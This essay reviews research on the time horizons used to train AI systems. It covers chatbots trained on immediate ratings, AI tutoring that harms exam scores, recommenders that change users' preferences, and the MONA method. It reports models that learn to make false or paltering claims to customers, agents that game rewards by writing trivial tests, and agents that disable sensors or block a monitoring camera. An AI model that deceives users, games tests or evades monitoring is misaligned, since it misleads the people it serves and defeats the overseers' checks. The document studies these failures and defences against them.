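Both kinds of training affected how the models answered questions unrelated to shopping. TruthfulQA tests whether a model picks the true answer to questions that tend to elicit false ones. After ordinary RLHF on shopping conversations alone, the models did worse on it than before, while the models trained with hindsight improved. The 2026 version adds two more benchmarks, HaluEval and TrustLLM, on which the models trained with hindsight again did better than those trained with RLHF.

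*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a follow-up study by Liang, Hu and colleagues, examined RLHF's effects on the same models. It compared Llama-3-8B's claims with the product information the model had received.

| Information the chatbot had | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

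If half of the products have the feature, a customer who hears that a product has it could be 88% sure that it does before RLHF, but only 59% sure afterwards.

The researchers also estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. After RLHF, these estimates had changed less than the model's claims. RLHF seems to have left most of the model's knowledge intact while weakening the link between that knowledge and its statements to the customer.

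The most harmful tactic after RLHF was *paltering*, which means misleading someone with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering answers were associated with a utility about 0.49 lower than other answers before RLHF and about 0.89 lower afterwards. A grader who checks each statement for accuracy could miss paltering, but a customer who ends up with the wrong product would notice.

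The increase in false claims is much larger than the average 4.2-percentage-point rise in sycophancy that Yang and colleagues measured after preference training. The open models in that study had learned from general preference data, whereas these chatbots learned only from customer satisfaction, often in scenarios where the truth was disappointing. The experiment therefore shows how harmful immediate ratings can be when they are the only reward, but not how much they distort a typical chatbot. Largely the same researchers ran the follow-up, using the same trained models, and no independent team appears to have repeated the original experiment.

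### Rewards for whole conversations

RLHS extends the judgement past the end of a conversation. Other researchers keep it within the conversation but judge a reply by what it leads to. In *CollabLLM* (2025), Wu, Galley and colleagues define the reward for a reply as

average over simulated continuations of R(whole conversation)

where R adds a score for completing the task and a score for engaging the user, and subtracts a penalty for length. A second model plays the user and continues the conversation for up to three more turns.

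Counting later turns changes which replies training favours. In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words but leaves out several details. The chatbot can guess the details and write a complete program, or ask what the user wants. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the program, although it was wrong. When Wu and colleagues counted the next two or three turns, the question scored much higher because the user's answer led to a correct program.

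In a test with 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant's help, satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the model before this training, and people spent 10.4% less time. The model also learned to ask more questions than it needed to. On a separate test, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16%, but it answered 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

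*Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a stricter arrangement, in which the only reward comes once the outcome of the conversation is known, for instance when a customer's problem is solved. This makes it harder to assign credit because, as *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) points out, the reward shows whether a conversation succeeded but not where it changed course. That paper uses the user's next message as evidence about the steps just before it, and finds that this helps only when users' reactions are informative. *UserRL* (2025) trains models with simulated users and rewards individual turns. In one of its schemes, each turn also gets credit for later rewards, reduced by a discount factor. Longer episodes give a system more steps in which to find an unwanted way of earning the reward, which is one argument for short horizons.

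Hindsight can come as early as the user's next message. If a user asks for a yes or no, gets a paragraph and complains, the complaint is evidence that the paragraph was wrong. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) shows the model this complaint and recalculates the probability of each word in its earlier reply. Training then reinforces the words that became more likely and discourages those that became less likely. This method needs no ratings, but it works only for faults that the user notices immediately. It would have missed the false claim about 8K, because the customer believed it and would have replied with thanks.

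### Outcomes that take days or weeks

None of these methods trains a chatbot on what happened to real people weeks after a conversation. RLHS avoids the wait because the simulation can reveal at once whether a television has 8K. Each episode also contains only one purchase, so the chatbot never deals with an angry returning customer. Much of the advice people ask for is harder to judge. *Position* gives the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about another person's ambiguous romantic signals. Each reassuring answer looks fine by itself, but over several weeks such answers can delay an honest look at the situation.

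*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to using a real delay, though it had only eight participants. Its browser extension, BITE, prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation straight away and again when they open an email on a related subject, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. Over two weeks, the researchers collected 71 pairs of ratings, with the two ratings in a pair 44 hours apart on average.

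People changed their rating of how much they trusted the answer in 40 of the 71 cases, lowering it in 32. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT described, then learned it had been repealed. Others raised their ratings after checking an answer against other sources.

Trust fell by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.045). This is weak evidence, because only trust changed significantly among the five kinds of rating tested, and the 71 pairs came from only eight people. In addition, 69% of the conversations were about homework. BITE shows that researchers can collect delayed ratings during everyday use, but it doesn't train a model or determine which of the two ratings is right.

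Training has included delays of weeks only in simulation, with agents that run a business. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) puts AI agents in charge of buying for a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler for 90 days. In some versions, restaurants that receive incomplete deliveries gradually order less. After three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short, the wholesaler loses two thirds of those restaurants' orders. An agent can prevent this by paying more for emergency supplies, which lowers that day's profit.

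Most current models handled this badly. Only three of 16 earned more on average than a simple fixed buying rule. Among nine models examined more closely, agents wrote down the connection between falling orders and their own short deliveries in 21.4% of the relevant runs, and in only 3.7% did they also protect all their customers within the next three days.

To train an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, the researchers restarted old runs from a day between 60 and 85 and had the model finish the quarter four times from that point. A continuation earned a reward only if its final profit beat that of the original run. Each decision could therefore get credit or blame for results up to 30 simulated days later. An agent might still gain by neglecting its customers just before the end, so the final profit includes a deduction for the orders the business can expect to lose over the next 28 days. The deduction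 extends the horizon beyond the last simulated day without a longer simulation.

Bansal and colleagues tested the model on a business it had not seen, in 12 quarters before training and 12 after. Both times, its instructions included protecting all customers from the start. Training made it better at following that instruction.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Times it withdrew protection, per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
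| Quarters with a loss above $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Average result | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

The improvement of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could be due to chance. The model still lost money because it held too little stock and relied on expensive emergency purchases to keep its promises. Training with a longer horizon helped it stick to a sensible policy but did not teach it to make that policy affordable.

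Simulating a wholesaler's accounts is much easier than simulating a person's life. *Position* suggests training a separate model to predict from the first part of a conversation how it will eventually turn out, so that a chatbot could receive its reward without anyone waiting for the outcome. Researchers would still have to collect real outcomes to train the predictor. Because the predictor would base its forecast on the conversation, a chatbot could learn to write whatever raises that forecast, just as the chatbot in the television example learned to raise the customer's forecast.

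## AI tutoring that raises practice scores and lowers exam scores

Schools routinely use exams to measure what students can do after help is removed, which makes it easier to compare immediate and later results in tutoring than in most uses of a chatbot. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reports this comparison for nearly a thousand students at a large high school in Turkey.

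### Three groups in a Turkish high school

In the autumn of 2023, about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute sessions that covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session, the teacher went over a topic the class had already studied. Students worked through practice problems, then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem tested the same idea as one of the practice problems. Practice and exam scores both counted towards students' grades, and outside graders who did not know the students marked the papers.

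The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to three groups, which differed only during practice. The control group had textbooks and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4 with a short prompt that contained the problem and instructions to tutor the student and do what the student asked. The third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model and chat window but a much longer prompt.

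For that prompt, teachers had written a correct solution to each problem, listed the mistakes students were likely to make, and explained how to respond to them. GPT Tutor had to ask what the student had already tried, give as little information as possible at first, and never reveal the full solution. One problem was to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. GPT Base would typically just solve it, while GPT Tutor was instructed to start by asking what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines and to warn anyone who gave the slope as 2 instead of 2/3.

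The table gives scores out of 100. The rows for the two chatbots add each one's estimated effect to the control group's average.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The exam drop of 5.4 points is about a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely students' scores vary. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127%. Its safeguards removed nearly all of the harm to exam scores, but students did no better in the exam than they would have without it.

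### What students did with the plain chatbot

By the fourth session, 62% of students' opening messages to GPT Base asked for the answer or just repeated the question. With GPT Tutor, the most common opening message by then was the student's own attempt at an answer.

Students more likely did badly in the exam because they copied GPT Base's answers than because they learned faulty methods from it. When Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was correct only 51% of the time. But its reasoning mistakes lowered practice scores without any detectable further effect on the matching exam problems. Students who read the solutions should also have caught arithmetic errors more easily than faulty reasoning, yet both kinds of error lowered practice scores about equally.

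The experiment can't fully settle this, because GPT Tutor, unlike GPT Base, had the correct solutions and was also instructed not to give them away. A fourth group, using a chatbot that had the correct solutions and gave them on request, would have separated the effects of these two differences.

Such a chatbot now exists, since current models rarely get school mathematics wrong. As a rough guide, the study's regression implies that on a problem where GPT-4 made no errors, GPT Base raised the practice score by 36 points, slightly more than GPT Tutor's 34. It also implies that GPT Base lowered the exam score by 3.5 points, though the true effect could be zero or as bad as the average loss. Problems that GPT-4 always solved may also have differed in other ways. Still, a more accurate chatbot would probably make practice scores a worse guide to learning, because GPT-4's errors kept GPT Base's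 practice scores well below GPT Tutor's.

### Why practice scores and ratings would have approved it

A company that compared GPT Base with textbooks only on practice scores would have seen an improvement of almost half. Asking the students wouldn't have revealed the harm to their exam scores. In a survey after each exam, those who had used GPT Base rated their learning and performance no lower than the control group rated its own. They were also willing to give up about two more minutes of exam time for AI help. Students who had used GPT Tutor wrongly believed they had done better in the exam, and would have given up nearly four more minutes.

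Practice scores and the willingness to trade exam time both correctly ranked GPT Tutor above GPT Base, but they also ranked GPT Base above having no chatbot, which was wrong.

Students filled in the survey after the exam, so they had some of the hindsight that Liang and colleagues gave their simulated shoppers, but it helped less here. A shopper who takes a television home can check whether it has 8K resolution, but a student can't find out how the exam would have gone after an hour of unaided practice. Waiting longer to ask for a rating wouldn't help, because only a control group can show that.

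The exam took place in the same 90-minute session as the practice, so a developer could have discovered this harm in an afternoon by testing students without the chatbot. GPT Base's results looked good mainly because practice scores were the wrong thing to measure. OpenAI also measured the wrong thing with its April 2025 update. A same-day exam can't show whether the gap would have closed or widened a month later.

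The same difficulty arises wherever people show their work but not how they produced it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) points out that two programmers can produce the same output with AI even though one uses it to practise and the other to avoid practising. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice site that doesn't enforce limits on AI, and matched them to the entry lists of two international contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The patterns are consistent with the contests' qualifying rounds admitting programmers who use AI to practise and excluding those who use it to avoid practising.

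### Other tests of what people can do alone

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where the researchers did the work. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time, partly because some people spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to it.

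Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the developers who had AI into six patterns of use. Those who handed over the whole task finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Those who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. The highest average, 86%, came from people who had the AI write code and then made sure they understood it. But the six patterns covered only 26 people, who chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so people who were already better learners may have chosen the patterns with higher scores.

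*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger online experiments, each lasting about 15 minutes. Participants solved problems with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had each solution, so participants could get it by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone.

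| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 305 people | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions with a pretest, 585 people | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension, 168 people | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. It excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, and solving three was easy with GPT-5's help. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only six of the 191 with AI, so the control group lost more of its weakest members. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded people based on a pretest taken without AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to six, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

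In that experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used GPT-5 mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. People who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. All the groups had done about equally well on the pretest.

Skipping a problem is a weak measure of persistence in this setting, because participants knew their pay didn't depend on correct answers and there was no penalty for skipping. Some may also have stopped trying because they were annoyed to lose the sidebar, and that annoyance could have passed by the next day. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours, let alone months.

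In all of these experiments, the control group was practising while many people in the AI group were getting answers from the AI. Lower scores afterwards may therefore mean only that they had learned less, not that they had lost any ability. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked at whether people lost a skill they already had. They studied doctors in Poland who examine the colon for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before AI came into routine use, and in 22.4% of those they performed without AI in the following three months.

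The study covered more than 1,400 colonoscopies without AI, and HMP Global Learning Network gives the 95% confidence interval for the decline as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Nobody randomised the introduction of AI, so other things, such as the mix of patients, may have changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. If AI did cause it, experienced doctors lost about a fifth of their detection rate in three months.

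### Where AI helped people learn

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite of the Turkish result. They asked undergraduates to learn a new topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Access to AI raised test scores by 0.25 standard deviations, partly because students with AI spent less time writing and more time looking for information. The gain was still there a week later.

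That suggests that whether AI helps or harms may depend mostly on which part of the work it takes over, which would explain the conflict. The American undergraduates had help with the writing and used the time they saved to study what the test covered. In the Turkish classrooms, GPT Base solved the problems for students, and the exam required them to solve problems themselves.

Other results fit this. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints by ChatGPT, hints by human tutors, or no hints. Only the group with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than the group with none, although the two hint groups did not differ significantly from each other. gentic.news' *GPT-4o Tutor Boosts High School Test Scores by 0.15 Standard Deviations* describes a more recent trial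 in which the AI tutor personalised the problems for each high school student. The researchers estimated that the gain in test scores was equivalent to as much as six to nine months of extra schooling.

A 2025 World Bank working paper also reports gains from after-school sessions in Nigeria, held in June and July 2024, in which teachers guided students' use of a chatbot. The comparison group had no sessions, so the extra hours with a teacher may explain part of the gains.

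| Study | What the AI supplied | When the test came | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Code and explanations | Straight afterwards | −0.74 |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Answers on request | Straight afterwards | −0.20 |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Answers on request | Same session | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Hints | Same session | −0.01 |
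| GPT-4o tutor trial | Personalised problems | Final test | +0.15 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Information and help with writing | At once and a week later | +0.25 |

The benefit also varies widely between students. *Does Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Students' Higher-Order Thinking?*, a meta-analysis of 29 experiments and quasi-experiments, puts the average benefit at 0.61 standard deviations. It was 0.86 for students who are good at planning and monitoring their own learning and 0.28 for those who are not. The second group most needs a tutor, but will probably benefit least from a chatbot that lets students decide when to ask for the answer.

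### Whether effects grow with time

Most of these experiments ended within a day or a week, so they can't show whether a small loss becomes a large one. The best evidence that it can comes from *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), which followed 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months. Students started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in scores between students who had started and those who had not.

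After students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished their homework in 30% less time. Within six months, their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Scores also fell by 18% on high school entrance exams and 24% on college entrance exams, but the full drop took about two years to appear. A school that judged AI by homework would have seen only improvement, and one that waited a year for entrance exam results would still have underestimated the damage.

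The students were not randomly assigned to use AI. Some might have turned to AI because they were already about to fall behind, perhaps because of trouble at home, and the method would wrongly count some of their decline as an effect of AI. However, another large study found a similar effect. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers eleven quarters of student work on a commercial mathematics platform after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems that were more and less susceptible to AI, and supervised work with unsupervised work, and finds that students spent less time on problems and learned less from them.

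Outside education, the evidence that effects accumulate is weaker. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot for four weeks. People who used the chatbots more were lonelier and more dependent on them, but participants chose how much to use them, and lonely people may chat more. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2026) state their result in their title, *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. A developer who counted followed advice as a success would have overestimated how much the chatbot helped those people.

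Longer exposure can also have little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

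Weeks may be the wrong measure of exposure. If the policy seldom came up, eight weeks could have involved less persuasion than one conversation about it. Chinese students, however, could use AI on their homework every evening. Each new topic in mathematics also builds on earlier ones, so a gap in algebra makes the next year harder. A designer guessing an effect span should therefore ask how often the system will act on a person and whether each effect makes the next one larger.

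### Alignment myopia

Denton and colleagues use the term *alignment myopia* for training that concentrates on people's immediate preferences and neglects later consequences. They argue that these preferences are an unreliable guide to what benefits people. The Turkish survey supports this, since students valued a chatbot that lowered their grades. It also shows that immediate preferences contain some information about what benefits students, since the classes with the harmless chatbot valued AI help more than the classes with the harmful one.

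The paper's evidence for long-run harm is weaker than its table of "longitudinal" risks suggests. As evidence of impaired skill acquisition, the table lists Shen and Tamkin's experiment, in which people had at most 35 minutes with the library, and Liu and colleagues' experiments, which lasted about 15 minutes. The paper also cites Fang and colleagues' four-week trial as evidence of long-term social withdrawal. Its best example is a year-long study of cancer specialists, who became more productive at first but gradually lost expertise. Strömberg and colleagues' two-year results would support the argument better than most of the studies in the table.

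Denton and colleagues say that training is not the only cause of these harms, and the Turkish experiment supports this more strongly than their own examples do. GPT Base and GPT Tutor were the same trained model, and the harm nearly vanished when the prompt changed. This did not require OpenAI to retrain GPT-4 with a longer optimisation horizon, but teachers had to write solutions to 57 practice problems and list the mistakes students were likely to make. A model trained to teach might not need that material.

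Attributing harm to a model's behaviour is harder outside an experiment. Bastani and colleagues could trace the lower exam scores to one prompt because they had randomised it. Strömberg and colleagues followed students for much longer, but they estimated the effect of using AI in general. A developer who read their paper would learn that something was going wrong, but not which behaviour to change or whether its own model was responsible.

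*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the records companies collect mostly show people using skills they already have, and seldom show whether they are acquiring new ones. Controlled studies can measure learning, but not at the scale of ordinary chatbot use. A company could combine usage data with a controlled study by turning on a hints-first mode in randomly chosen schools and comparing their exam results with those of other schools at the end of the year.

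Critics can call any such mode paternalistic because it refuses what the student has asked for. Denton and colleagues accept that ideas of well-being differ between people and cultures. They say developers should work out where immediate and later interests conflict, and be open about how they balance them. They don't want to abolish short-term usefulness or impose a single fixed idea of long-term welfare.

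This answers the objection that they would impose one idea of a good life on everyone, but it doesn't settle who decides when a user and a developer disagree. Being open about a value judgement doesn't give a company the right to make it for someone else. The question hardly arose in the Turkish school, because the students were there to learn mathematics and their own teachers had written the material behind GPT Tutor's hints. But an adult who asks a chatbot to add two fractions for a recipe may not want to get better at fractions, and a hint would just be annoying.

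For people who want to learn, the least paternalistic option is to let them choose hints in advance, before they are stuck and tempted to ask for the answer. Liu and colleagues doubt that such changes can be more than "band-aids" while AI that does the work remains so tempting. GPT Tutor's results are more encouraging, but a teacher and a staff member were in the room to stop students from opening other websites. At home, a student who gets a hint from one chatbot can ask another for the answer.

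## Training that looks only one step ahead

A longer optimisation horizon gives a system credit for later rewards, which it can earn by doing its task well or by changing the people who give them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the risk of such influence with a model in which a person's preferences can change during the interaction, partly because of what the system does.

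### Influence that pays off from the third step

In the paper's main example, a recommender can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want them at first, but if the recommender shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who wants more. He returns to his old self only if the recommender then leaves him alone. The reward at each step depends on what Bob wants at that moment, much as it does in an app that counts clicks.

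| | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he started | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

The recommender can change Bob in a single step. Whether it gains by doing so depends on how many steps count.

| Steps counted | Always leave him alone | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

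The system leaves Bob alone if it counts one or two steps, but turns him into a conspiracy theorist if it counts three or more. With a discount factor g and no end date, changing Bob gives the system more reward whenever g is above 0.55, an effective horizon of just over two steps. The earlier feed example used a g of 0.99, far above that threshold.

Carroll and colleagues then give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and a fitness app can nudge her to exercise. The nudge annoys her, but once she has started she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would want the app to nudge Diana but not want the recommender to convert Bob, yet the two problems are mathematically identical. A one-step horizon therefore removes the incentive to nudge Diana along with the incentive to convert Bob.

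The difficulty is deciding whether to count the preferences Bob has at the start, at each moment, or at the end. Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers. Each either permits influence that people would object to or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice.

### Why a longer horizon can help or harm

Carroll and colleagues describe three ways in which the horizon affects the incentive to influence people. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, because an agent can't learn a manipulation that takes 20 steps if its training looks only 10 steps ahead. It also gives influence more time to make up for an initial loss of reward, as in Bob's case. But it can also expose later losses, which weaken the incentive. Clickbait gets a click now but erodes the user's trust, so a one-step recommender chooses it and a recommender with a longer horizon may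 not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

These effects explain why earlier researchers gave conflicting advice about horizons. All of them can occur with the same kind of influence. In another of the paper's examples, changing a person's preferences takes two steps, each with a reward of −10. The reward then starts at 9 and falls by 1 each step, eventually becoming negative. Leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 per step.

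| Steps counted | Leave the person alone | Influence the person | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 | leave alone |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | influence |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | influence |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | leave alone |

Extending the horizon from 4 steps to 12 would create an incentive to influence the person, but extending it further to 20 would remove that incentive.

This doesn't establish Chang's strict rule that consequences should count for as long as they unfold, because a longer horizon reveals a harm only if the harm eventually lowers the reward. Bob the conspiracy theorist stays satisfied forever, so extending the horizon never makes the recommender leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a simplified setting with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible switch between them. If the changed person gives a higher average reward in the long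 run than the unchanged one could, influencing the person is optimal once the horizon is long enough.

A designer who lengthens the horizon may also trade one kind of influence for another. In a hypothetical case, a platform lengthens its recommender's horizon to get rid of clickbait, and the recommender then learns to make people addicted, a strategy that takes too many steps for a myopic system to learn. Objectives based on return visits can lead to this problem, although Carroll and colleagues say it is still an empirical question whether real recommenders find such strategies.

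### Earlier simulations of recommenders

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, considered a recommender whose designers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve by learning what its users like, or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. The designers want only the first, but the incentive for the second may stay hidden until they change the learning algorithm or how they train it. Krueger and colleagues' proposed remedy worked in simple test environments but not well in simulated content recommendation.

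A stated horizon of one step therefore doesn't rule out long-term influence. Suppose a platform trains its ranking only on the next click, but every three months its engineers keep whichever version retained the most users. This selection can reward long-term influence on users even though no single training step does. Carroll and colleagues warn that it is often hard to tell whether a system is truly myopic.

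Carroll and three colleagues had earlier tried to reduce influence by changing the objective. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), they trained simulated recommenders with and without a penalty for shifting users' preferences, then scored the recommendations in several ways.

| Preferences used for scoring | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those users had after the recommender influenced them | 7.49 | 5.28 |
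| Those users had at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those users would have developed with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The first row corresponds to an engagement metric, and the recommender without the penalty looks better there. Judged by the users' original preferences, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The pattern was similar when the researchers estimated how preferences change instead of using the simulator's true rules. But they wrote those rules themselves, so the results show that the problem can occur, but not how common it is on real platforms.

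### Separating the judge's horizon from the optimiser's

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes keeping the optimisation short-sighted and getting the foresight from approval of the agent's actions. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed the method to counter *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high return through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps, such as disabling a sensor and later exploiting the gap in monitoring.

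Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

r₁ + g·r₂ + g²·r₃ + … until the end of the episode

where r₁ is the immediate reward and the later rewards depend on what the agent does next. MONA favours the action that maximises

r₁ + A

where A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. The overseer, who may be a person or another model, makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. In effect, g is zero and the overseer's forecast replaces all the later terms.

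In the first section's example, an action is worth +1 today and −0.05 on every later day. A purely myopic system takes it. If an overseer foresees a year of losses, then A is −18.25, the total is −17.25 and a MONA agent declines. The agent optimises over only one step, but it gets the same total as a system with a 365-day horizon because the overseer's judgement covers the whole year.

Short-sighted optimising and far-sighted judging are therefore compatible. A designer can meet Chang's requirement through the overseer's estimate without raising g at all.

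Farquhar and colleagues also prove that, in principle, MONA need not reduce performance. The best action now is the one that maximizes the immediate reward plus the value of the best continuation, so an overseer who knew that value exactly would lead a one-step agent to the best policy for the whole task. If the overseer knows only how well an expert would do from each point, the agent still does at least as well as the expert.

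An overseer's perfect foresight doesn't guarantee safety, though. If the overseer exactly predicts a flawed reward, the best policy will include the reward hack, and the agent will learn it. The protection comes from an overseer who approves actions for reasons they understand and endorse.

### What the agent has an incentive to control

An agent has a *control incentive* over something if it could score higher by setting that thing directly. Farquhar and colleagues prove which control incentives each kind of training creates when the agent chooses an action:

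| | Ordinary agent | MONA agent |
|---|---|---|
| The state that the action immediately produces | yes | yes |
| The immediate reward | yes | yes |
| The overseer's approval of this action | not used | yes |
| All later states and rewards | yes | no |

The proof uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in training. MONA leaves out later rewards when evaluating the present action, so no such path runs through the later states.

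Suppose an agent could earn extra reward ten steps later by disabling a sensor now. Ordinary training reinforces this action because it credits the action with the later reward. With MONA, the agent gains nothing from disabling the sensor unless the overseer thinks it is a good idea.

But a MONA agent still has an incentive to control the overseer's approval, so it can gain by making a bad action look good. The agent may also happen to carry out the first half of a hack because that half earns immediate reward, and then learn to exploit it. The theorem concerns incentives and doesn't guarantee how a trained agent will behave.

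### Writing tests that are easy to pass

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, solved small programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the expected output. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but didn't check whether they covered the problem. The first copy then wrote the program, and its reward was mainly the share of its own tests that the program passed.

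The researchers trained one set of agents in the ordinary way and another with MONA, using exactly the same rewards. They differed only in whether the choice of tests got credit for the program's later score. The score for tests had a tenth of the weight of the score for code, so the totals might look like this:

| | Score for tests | Score for code | Total for both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten thorough tests, program passes six | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
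| One trivial test repeated ten times, program passes all | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they lead to a higher total score. MONA uses only the scores for the tests themselves, which are equal, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer trivial ones.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents behaved as this calculation predicts. Asked for a program to sort a list, one agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed. A MONA agent given the same problem wrote a program that sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary agents often wrote programs that returned a constant.

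The ordinary agents earned more measured reward, but the MONA agents did better on separate tests that the agents hadn't written, so a developer who had only the measured reward would have chosen the worse programmer. The researchers could see a difference in the tests the agents wrote before the hacking was clear in the training curves. For a problem that asked for a program to capitalise the first and last letter of every word, an ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string, while a MONA agent included whole sentences.

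The comparison is convincing because the rewards were identical and the researchers repeated the training ten times for each method. It is also artificial, because Gemini was already good at such problems and the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. MONA also doesn't prevent a hack that fits within one step. For example, in the second step, the agent could write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers without solving the problem.

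### Blocking the camera

The other experiment used a much simpler agent over more steps. The agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. It gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first one as well.

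If the intended job takes six steps, the agent earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94. If the hack takes 16, the agent earns 2 − 0.16 = 1.84. An agent that looks far enough ahead will find the hack more rewarding.

The researchers could set the optimisation horizon to any number of steps M, with the agent maximising

r₁ + g·r₂ + … + rewards up to the horizon M + the overseer's estimate of what follows

This differs from lowering g because rewards beyond the horizon have zero weight. The method is MONA when M = 1 and ordinary training when M equals the whole episode. The overseer's estimates came from a policy that does the job as intended, with one box.

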